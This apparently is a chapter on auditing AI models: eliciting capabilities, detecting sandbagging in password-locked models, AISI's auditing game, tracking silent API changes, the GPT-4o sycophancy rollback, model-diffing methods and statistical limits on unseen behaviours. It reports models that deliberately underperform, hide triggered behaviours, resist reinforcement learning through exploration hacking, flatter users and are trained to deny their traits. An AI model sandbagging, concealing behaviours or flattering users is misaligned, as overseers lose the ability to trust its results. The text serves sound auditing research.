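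Under METR's guidelines, the evaluator should fix spurious failures and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Failures without an obvious remedy, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea, count as real only after the evaluator has tried to fix them on a separate set of practice tasks. Some failures fall between these two categories because no single instruction suits every task. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on one task but avoid a serious mistake on another.

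Auditors can use this sorting as a routine, though METR described it as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation that way. Counting refusals as successes is a cautious assumption when the question is how dangerous a model might be, but it can overstate the model's abilities, because a model can refuse a task that it couldn't have done anyway. Training the refusals away and repeating the test would show whether the model can do the task.

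### Improvements that arrive after the test

Even a thorough test can go out of date without any change to the model's weights. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) review what they call post-training enhancements. These include tools, prompting methods, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work), ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for finetuning.

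To compare such different techniques, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model trained with an amount of computation C performs as well, once enhanced, as an ordinary model trained with a larger amount C′. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

One example was Toolformer, a small language model finetuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain was therefore at least 20 on those benchmarks, and the finetuning used only about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Most of the enhancements in the review had a gain above 5.

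Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and describe the individual estimates as uncertain. A gain on arithmetic is also weak evidence about other skills. The figures describe models that are now several generations old, but the difference in cost still matters for an inventory because very few organisations can afford to train a leading model, while many can write a new harness for one, perhaps without the developer hearing about it.

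The review suggests leaving a safety buffer by introducing protective measures at a capability level somewhat below the dangerous one. METR (2024) proposed a similar margin and tried to estimate its size with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A buffer is sensible, but choosing its size requires forecasting what other people will invent. A modest buffer could fail badly. On ARC-AGI-3, a change of harness raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0% at low reasoning effort.

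### Password-locked models

A model may also score low because something makes it underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might arrange this to pass an inspection, much as Volkswagen hid the emissions of its diesel cars. It could happen by accident if training meant to delete dangerous knowledge only stops the model from showing it. A model might also sandbag as part of its own plan. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

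Natural examples of models with hidden capabilities are scarce, so Greenblatt and colleagues made artificial ones. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They could then try to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compare the result with how well the model performed when given the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, finetuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject often recovered hidden performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

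Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered less of the locked model's ability. This is a problem for auditors of very capable models, who may have nobody able to write a good demonstration. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the model's attempts. It often worked, but it can reward only what the model tries. When the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics, it hardly ever produced a correct solution, so the training had little to reinforce.

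A model could exploit this weakness by deliberately avoiding good answers. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this. The models could resist reinforcement learning, but finetuning on worked examples quickly recovered the suppressed ability.

### AISI's auditing game

Unlike Greenblatt and colleagues, an auditor doesn't know which models have a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, tested whether a team could identify such models. A red team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. A blue team had to tell them apart, with access to the weights, the test transcripts and a small trusted model for comparison.

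The red team also made the harmless models look odd, so that the blue team couldn't win by suspecting everything unusual. Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar did this on many tasks unless the prompt began with a meaningless password. Oak did it only on security puzzles, and stopped when the tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

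The blue team was not allowed to train the models during its first 160 person-hours, but was allowed to during the next 80. The table shows the team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on security puzzles, with double negatives | 93% | 49% |
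| Baobab | Harmless, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a padded copy of the trusted small model | 95% | 95% |

To win, the team had to estimate the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for sandbaggers and 50% or less for harmless models, which probably made it exaggerate its estimates. Even so, it classified only one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average. Before training, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment.

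Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model. When asked to count the instruments in a list, it answered 8 instead of 11, and its working was muddled like a small model's. An AI agent that analysed transcripts flagged Baobab as sandbagging, partly because its accuracy of 49.9% was suspiciously close to half. The blue team also found Yew's behaviour suspicious, although it was just the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing.

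Changing the prompt didn't separate sandbaggers from harmless models either. Some prompts, even ones unrelated to the task, raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of sandbaggers. Probes trained to detect deception did better, and gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. But double negatives also triggered the probes, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

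### Why training restores performance better than it exposes sandbagging

In the second phase, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving an evaluation task and finetuned the suspect model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password, and the team identified it. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security puzzles, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* therefore reports that one example restored full performance in every case.

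One worked answer can hardly teach a model graduate-level physics, so if training on it makes the model's score jump across a whole set of physics questions, most of the ability must have been there already. But the jump doesn't show why the model hadn't used that ability. The training also raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and the trusted model's score on a set of reasoning tasks by the same amount. Neither model was sandbagging, but both had been performing below their ability.

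The size of the jump isn't a reliable guide either. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so about 22 points of its 35-point jump came from something other than undoing the sandbagging. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after training, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training scored highest, which can inflate a gain. With limited-parameter finetuning, it is similarly hard to tell whether training revealed a capability or taught it.

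To find out what a model can do, an auditor can train it on the task and record the higher score in the inventory. Training removes both deliberate and accidental underperformance, so the auditor doesn't need to know which one caused the lower score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for dangerous capabilities. Detecting deliberate underperformance still matters, because a model or developer that conceals one ability may be concealing other things.

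Auditors can't rely on training a model on one task to reveal what it can do on another. Training Cedar on science questions improved its results on other tasks, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its results on security puzzles. Open-ended work such as research may have no reference answers to train on, and outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that learned to sandbag on its own. The game had only one blue team and too few models to estimate a detection rate, but it did show ways each method can fail.

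### What "capability not found" should state

An entry that reports a failure should let a reader judge how hard the auditor tried. Here is an invented example for a model that failed a long cyber exercise.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Result | 0 of 20 runs completed the exercise |
| System | Version of the weights, system prompt and sampling settings |
| Harness and tools | Command line and browser, with reasoning kept between steps |
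| Budget | 10 million tokens per run, and 13 runs reached the limit |
| Prompts | Six tried on practice tasks, and the best one used |
| Refusals | Two, both repeated on a copy trained not to refuse |
| Training | One worked solution to a similar exercise, with no improvement |
| Not tried | Several agents working together |
| Date | September 2026 |

This entry supports little more than "not found within 10 million tokens", because most of the runs ended at that limit. If the entry left out the token budget, it would look like good evidence that the model can't do the exercise.

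The effort put into elicitation should also match what likely attackers could manage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy 75% on this criterion. The policy promised to scale elicitation to the resources of likely attackers, and mentioned finetuning and groups of agents, but it didn't specify those resources or how much computation the finetuning would use, and a reader needs both numbers.

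Under METR's guidelines, evaluators also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to prove them wrong. This is a good test of an entry because people who have spent weeks on one harness may miss its flaws.

Readers can use the date of a test to work out which tools and methods were available to the auditor. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* recommends repeating capability tests as scaffolding and post-training methods advance. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the tests and add restrictions if the results change. For an open-weights model, a new test can correct the inventory, but anyone who has downloaded the model can already use the capability.

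## How can anyone find out what an update changed?

Each entry in a behavioural inventory describes one version of a model, so an update can make any entry wrong. The developer knows that it has released an update, but customers and outside auditors often have to work out whether the model has changed before they can investigate how.

Many companies that host models offer endpoints (addresses to which other programs send requests) with a version in the name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Like a vehicle's software version number, the name is supposed to identify what is running. But the company could keep the same name while switching to different processors, storing the weights at lower precision to save money, or editing the system prompt.

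### Has the model changed?

An obvious test is to ask a model the same questions on two dates and compare the scores. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this with the March and June versions of OpenAI's models. In the first version of their study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that the model was getting worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the study had confused behaviour with capability. All the numbers in the test were prime. Whatever the number, the March version almost always said it was prime, and the June version almost always said it wasn't. The update had reversed the model's usual guess, but neither version could reliably recognise primes, so little ability had been lost.

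Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the 2023 study also compared versions that were openly different. An auditor may instead need to check a model that the provider claims not to have changed. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a test of whether an API, the interface through which programs use a hosted model, serves the weights that a developer has published.

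The auditor runs the published weights, sends the same prompts to the hosted model, and compares the two sets of responses. Let k(a, b) measure how similar two responses are, for example by counting the positions at which they match. The test calculates

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are responses from the published weights, y and y′ are responses from the hosted model, and E is the average over pairs. If the two sources behave identically, a response from one is as similar to the other's responses as to its own source's, and the expected result is zero. The test flagged 11 of 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. It didn't show why they differed, and lower precision or different software could be enough.

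### Tracking log probabilities

A response shows which tokens the software picked, but not how close the other candidates came. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the leading candidates. Chauvin and colleagues use these numbers to detect much smaller changes with much less text.

The auditor sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. These values vary slightly between identical requests, because servers process requests in batches of different sizes and on different machines, which changes the rounding. The auditor therefore collects N replies in each of two periods and averages the values for each token. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the auditor gives it the lowest value in that list. With n different tokens across all the replies,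 the test statistic is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|,

where āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods. If there were only two tokens, and their averages moved from −0.7 to −0.9 and from −1.5 to −1.4, S would be 0.15.

To test whether chance could explain that value, the auditor pools all 2N replies, splits them at random into two groups of N, and calculates S again. The auditor repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the original. A very small p-value means the two periods probably differ.

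Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change such tests can detect. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and made 58 altered versions of each. They finetuned some versions for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step, and altered others by deleting some of the weights or adding random noise to them. The table compares log-probability tracking with a two-sample test on text and with a test that repeats 100 algebra questions.

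| Method | AUC | Tokens per test | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 48 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | about 220,000 | $332 |
| Two-sample test on text | 0.670 | about 49,000 | $146 |

AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The error ranges for the top two methods overlap, but their costs differ enormously. Tracking also reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, compared with one in 16 for the algebra test and half for the text test.

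Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary finetuning. All three methods were worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of finetuning that uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices that are added to them. In the smallest Qwen model, one ordinary step moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step.

The researchers then sampled 189 real endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of these affected open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

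Nobody has confirmed these changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about them, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one flagged change was probably superficial, because the tokens' text changed but their probabilities didn't.

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the test harder to run. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test prompt and answer it with the old model. An alarm also doesn't show whether the weights or the processor changed, so auditors can use it mainly to decide when to run more expensive tests.

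A monitor also has to watch the system that people use. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok was involved in three incidents on the social network X after changes to its system prompt. In February, the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, and in July it posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. A monitor on xAI's API could have missed all three if the altered prompts applied only on X.

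### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a developer that knows when it changed a model can miss what the change did. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The company expected the difference to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. But the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

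OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the feedback from the buttons probably made the shift larger. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

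Before the release, automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, those users seemed to like it. Experts inside the company also spent time talking to the model. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some worried about its tone and style, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off.

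OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. The company relied on good metrics over a few people's contrary impressions. The A/B test was a poor independent check because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses that the new training rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on it.

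By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it later on 29 April.

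In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In a fuller account three days after the rollback finished, it promised to change its release process. It would test for sycophancy, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and describe known limitations even when an update seemed small.

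### Comparing the answers of two versions

The simplest way to look for changes is to rerun the inventory on the new version. Ciaperoni and colleagues define a behavioural shift as a change in some measure B that exceeds a chosen threshold ε:

|B(M_new) − B(M_old)| > ε.

In their invented example, a medical chatbot tells 90% of users with urgent symptoms to call for immediate help. After its prompt is changed to ask for step-by-step reasoning, it tells only 20% to do so. This drop of 70 percentage points counts as a shift if the threshold is ten.

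Changes in rare behaviours take far more testing to detect. If an update raises the rate of some behaviour from 1% to 2%, an auditor needs about 2,300 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

Rerunning the inventory can't reveal a behaviour that isn't in it. OpenAI could have repeated all its existing tests on GPT-4o and still had no measurement of sycophancy. Model diffing instead starts from the differences between two versions and tries to describe them.

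*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to find out what an update changed from the model's answers alone. Both versions answered the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group in a sentence, such as "the new version uses more tables".

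The second method passes both sets of answers through another model that has a sparse autoencoder. It picks the features that are active much more often on one version's answers, and a language model describes those features. The features come from the model with the autoencoder, so the auditor doesn't need access to the weights of either version.

Kempf and colleagues checked each description on 500 new prompts. A judge model compared the two answers and decided which version showed the behaviour more strongly, if either did. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge found a difference, and accuracy is the share of those prompts on which it chose the right version.

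The two methods produced descriptions with similar accuracy and frequency. Both detected the harmful advice from a version of Qwen 2.5 7B finetuned on risky financial advice. The description of this behaviour had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, so a developer that ranked differences by frequency would have put the most dangerous one near the bottom. Only the first method detected that the finetuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original.

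Both methods also found undocumented changes in a released model. Google's preview of a new Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7% in the stable version, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. The sparse-autoencoder method described the extra tables as an increase in vertical bars and hyphens, which is correct but less helpful.

Both methods failed to detect that a version of Gemma 2 9B had been trained to assume its users were female. They did detect that it gave shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself, but these were side effects of the training. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and it rarely showed even in the answers to those.

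An agent that chooses its own prompts might find more of what changed. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that when the change was subtle, agents with access to both versions did better than agents with access to only one. But on a model with a secret behaviour, the agents found other differences and missed the intended one. The post attributes this to how the model had been trained, which may be right, but an auditor who saw only the agent's list could not tell that something was missing.

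### Testing reported differences for chance

When someone asks a language model to describe how two sets of answers differ, it will nearly always report a difference. Some of these differences will be due to chance in the sample. If an auditor tests 50 false descriptions at the 5% significance level, two or three will pass on average.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that controls for this. It groups prompts by subject and gets answers from both versions. For each group, one model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how they differ. A second model then reads single answers to new prompts, without labels showing which version wrote them, and uses the hypothesis to score how well each answer fits the old version or the new one.

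If the hypothesis is useful, the scores for the two versions will separate, and a statistical test turns the separation into a p-value. The pipeline then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of all m hypotheses from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × 0.05,

and accepts the first k. With 50 hypotheses, a single one that stood out would need a p-value of 0.001 or less. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false.

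To test the pipeline, the researchers instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instructions. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the persona, even though all the prompts were about other subjects. This was a fairly easy test, because the instructions applied to every answer. A change that appears only in response to a trigger would be much harder to find.

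Pope and colleagues also examined three real kinds of modification. They compared a Llama model with a version that DeepSeek had trained on written reasoning from its R1 model, overwrote ten facts in the weights of a second Llama model, and studied a third that other researchers had finetuned to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses the pipeline accepted, averaged over three runs.

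| Modification | Statements about values and personality | Unfinished texts about people and groups | Questions about common misconceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on written reasoning | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Overwriting ten facts | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | fewer than 1 of 15 |

The ten new facts also changed the model's answers on subjects far removed from them. One fact concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model often introduced entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional test that compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change.

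The model trained to forget Harry Potter gave more incomplete and incorrect answers, but only on the unfinished texts, and the differences were mild. An auditor using only the personality statements would have reported no side effects.

Pope and colleagues take the zero in the table as a sign that the pipeline doesn't report differences that aren't there. The result is encouraging, but it can't give a false-alarm rate because that model really had changed. Comparing a model with an identical copy of itself would measure that rate directly.

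A hypothesis is accepted if it helps to tell the model's versions apart, so a long one can pass even if one of its claims is wrong. At about nine cents per hypothesis, a developer could afford to run the pipeline on every update, then have a person check the claims that matter.

### Comparing logits and weights

With more access, an auditor can look for changes that haven't yet affected the answers. A logit is the score a model gives to a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run the old and new versions on ordinary web text and calculate

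Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_new(x) − ℓᵛ_old(x),

where ℓᵛ(x) is the logit of token v after the text x. At each position they note the tokens whose logits rose the most, then count which ones recur across thousands of positions. If the new version has been finetuned on baking, "cake" may rise even in an article about football, though still not enough for the model to write it.

Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than an earlier method based on differences in activations. It still found more when the finetuning data contained twice as much ordinary text as text about the new subject. This mix makes the traces fainter and is closer to how developers train real models. On models with implanted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

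An auditor still has to interpret a list of tokens. Kocher and colleagues used a statistical technique to sort the tokens from one model into groups. The model had learned false facts about baking and computer code, and two of the groups matched those subjects. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters. These came from the headings of the training documents, but an auditor who hadn't seen those documents could have spent a long time looking for a behaviour behind them.

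The method needs logits for the whole vocabulary, which providers of hosted models rarely share, and it is easiest to apply when both versions split text into the same tokens. It therefore suits developers and auditors of open-weight models better than customers.

An auditor with both sets of weights can also subtract one from the other. The result, ΔW, is a set of large tables of numbers that are unreadable by themselves. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites each table as a sum of simpler ones:

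ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ….

Each term changes the model's computation in a single direction, with strength σ. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a forum post, describes the result of adding only the first term back to the original weights. The post hypothesises that this term, the strongest, holds the implanted behaviour, while weaker terms hold the later training to deny it. If so, the truncated model should have the behaviour and admit it.

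This worked much better on some of the AuditBench models, which have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them, than on others. After 15 prompts asking each truncated model about unusual traits, an investigator agent identified the behaviour in 85–98% of the models trained on documents, but in only 18–38% of those trained on transcripts. For example, the full version of the model that praises Anthropic researchers gave a vague answer about hedging, but the truncated version suggested that it might be too agreeable with people from prestigious institutions.

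A likely reason is that only the documents described each behaviour in words that a model could use to report it. The investigator was GPT-5, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues used the small Claude Haiku 4.5, so comparing the success rates may make the method look better than it is.

The hypothesis about the terms remains unproven, and the strongest term is much less useful when a model has several new behaviours. When the post's researchers tried the method on the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had learned to exploit 52 supposed errors in reward models, the first term revealed none of them and the first three together revealed three.

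*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports the same pattern for SVD and adds a method that needs only logits. The method amplifies the difference between the two versions' logits as the model generates text, so that tokens normally too unlikely to appear show up in the output. It did about as well as SVD, and it also worked without the original model when the auditor substituted a reference model given a safety prompt.

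Researchers have also used weight differences to find undocumented training in released models. *Watch the Weights* (2025) found that developers had finetuned models on equation solving, marketing strategies, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. For OLMo, whose training data is public, the researchers could check several findings against that data.

Finding out what someone trained a model on is easier than judging whether the training was harmful. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tested a version of the weight-difference approach for detecting harmful finetuning. That version scored between 0.57 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. On this evidence, weight differences are not a reliable alarm, though they might work better under other conditions, since the paper tested only LoRA updates and promotes a rival method.

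### Would a comparison have caught the GPT-4o change?

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a tool for comparing two models and suggests that such a tool might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. The tool is a crosscoder, a network that learns one set of features from the activations of both models. Ordinary crosscoders tend to match features even when one model has no real equivalent, so the new version reserves some features for each model alone. This lets it compare models with different architectures.

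When the researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature in Qwen for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and strengthening it produced strongly pro-government statements. This feature appeared in all five repetitions of the analysis, while a Llama feature for American superiority appeared in four. Strengthening the Llama feature changed the model's answers, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so it may matter little in normal use.

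Each comparison can produce thousands of features that only one model has, and few of them correspond to a meaningful risk, so someone still has to choose which to test. Anthropic hasn't tried the tool on its most advanced models, and nobody outside OpenAI can apply it to the two versions of GPT-4o.

Simpler methods might have been enough to find the flattery. Users noticed it within days, so it must have been common in ordinary conversations, and comparing a thousand pairs of answers would probably have revealed it. But the comparison would have shown that the model praised people more, while the A/B test suggested that people liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's testers had already raised concerns about the tone. A measured rate of flattery for each version would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling that something was off, but only if OpenAI had decided beforehand how large an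 increase would stop the release.

### Changes that users make

All these comparisons require someone to have both versions. Users of open-weight models constantly make new versions by finetuning the weights or compressing them to run on cheaper hardware. Some functions can be inactive in the released file and become active only after one of these changes. This can happen by accident, since even finetuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, or someone can plan it.

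An auditor who tests the released file may then find nothing, however long the search, because the function isn't active in that file. A matching hash provides no assurance about what a user makes from the file. Limited-parameter finetuning comes closest to a test for dormant functions. Kane and colleagues use it to bring out behaviours that a model already shows in some hidden context, but their experiments didn't examine functions that become active only after finetuning or compression.

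Auditors of an open-weight model should also test the compressed formats that most people will run, as well as a few copies finetuned for ordinary purposes, and record a separate hash for each version. Anyone who makes a different version should treat it as an update and compare it with the original before relying on the original's inventory.

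## How much of the inventory remains unseen?

A search for hidden behaviours usually stops when time or money runs out. The auditor can't list the behaviours the search missed, but can sometimes calculate how common they could be.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that a behaviour appears in a share p of a model's answers. An auditor examines n answers, each drawn independently from the same kind of use, and finds no case of it. The chance that a single answer lacks the behaviour is 1 − p, so the chance that all n lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the rate at which a clean result would be surprising, the auditor sets this chance at 5%:

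(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would find nothing, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

One million clean answers therefore give an upper limit of 3 in a million, which still allows 3,000 occurrences over a billion uses. The real number may be zero, but the auditor would need three billion clean answers to lower the limit to one in a billion.

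The limit is higher if the judge misses cases. If it catches a share s of them, the limit is 3/(sn), so when a judge that catches 60% finds no cases in a million answers, the limit is 5,000 occurrences in a billion uses. Measuring s is hard for a behaviour that nobody has seen in the model. Repeated sampling can also make a test look bigger than it is. An auditor who runs 1,000 prompts a thousand times each gets a million answers, but if the prompt alone determines whether the behaviour appears, the test has only 1,000 independent trials and the limit is 3 in 1,000.

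### A million attempts to make Qwen angry

According to Kane and colleagues, the WeirdChat search for odd behaviours tried roughly one million times to get Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to lash out at a user in anger, and roughly 920,000 times to get it to recommend hard drugs. It found no prompt that produced either behaviour. The rule of three would give upper limits of about 3.0 and 3.3 in a million on how often such attempts succeed, but neither limit strictly holds.

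The attempts weren't independent. One of Chowdhury and colleagues' two methods evolves new prompts from earlier ones, so a large number of attempts may be variations on far fewer ideas.

The prompts also did not come from real use. A search aimed at anger should provoke it more often than ordinary conversation does, so the real rate is probably below the limit. But the search covered only single prompts, and Gemma 3's breakdowns appeared only after several rejections. If Qwen gave angry responses only after a long argument, even a billion single prompts might not produce one.

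The failed searches are still informative because the same project found a prompt that made this model encourage a user who needed full-time care to end his life. The search could therefore get past the model's safety training for at least some behaviours. Limited-parameter finetuning, which doesn't depend on finding the right prompt, gave a similar result. Kane and colleagues first saw anger when they trained 10% of the trainable weights and drug recommendations at 15%, whereas 5% was enough for false claims of having run code. Together, these results are good evidence that no easy single prompt brings out anger or drug recommendations, but they don't give a rate.

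A developer could get a valid limit by drawing conversations at random from its logs, having the model answer them again, and judging the answers. The limit would apply to that product and its current users. It might no longer hold if a school bought the product or people started using it for something new.

### Butler and Finelli on ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not establish the failure rates such systems required, typically a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours.

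A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in ten hours has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so a test of one copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. A flight-control system that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the equivalent times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

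Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that if one version fails, another can still work. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 inputs, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same input once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can demonstrate independence at such low rates. The same objection applies to putting two filters around a language model, because a prompt that gets past one may well get past the other.

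Testing can't prove the software safe to that standard, though it may still be safe. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

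Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and doesn't have to wait for a flight to finish. If each answer cost a tenth of a cent, three billion answers would cost $3 million, which a large developer could afford. But Butler and Finelli also point out that testers have to check whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of those answers would leave 30 million for someone to check.

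### Estimating the chance of something new

The rule of three works for a behaviour that the auditor can name. For behaviours that nobody has named, the auditor can estimate how likely the next observation is to be of a new kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. If a sample of n observations contains f₁ kinds that appear exactly once, known as singletons, the Good–Turing estimate is

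U = f₁ / n.

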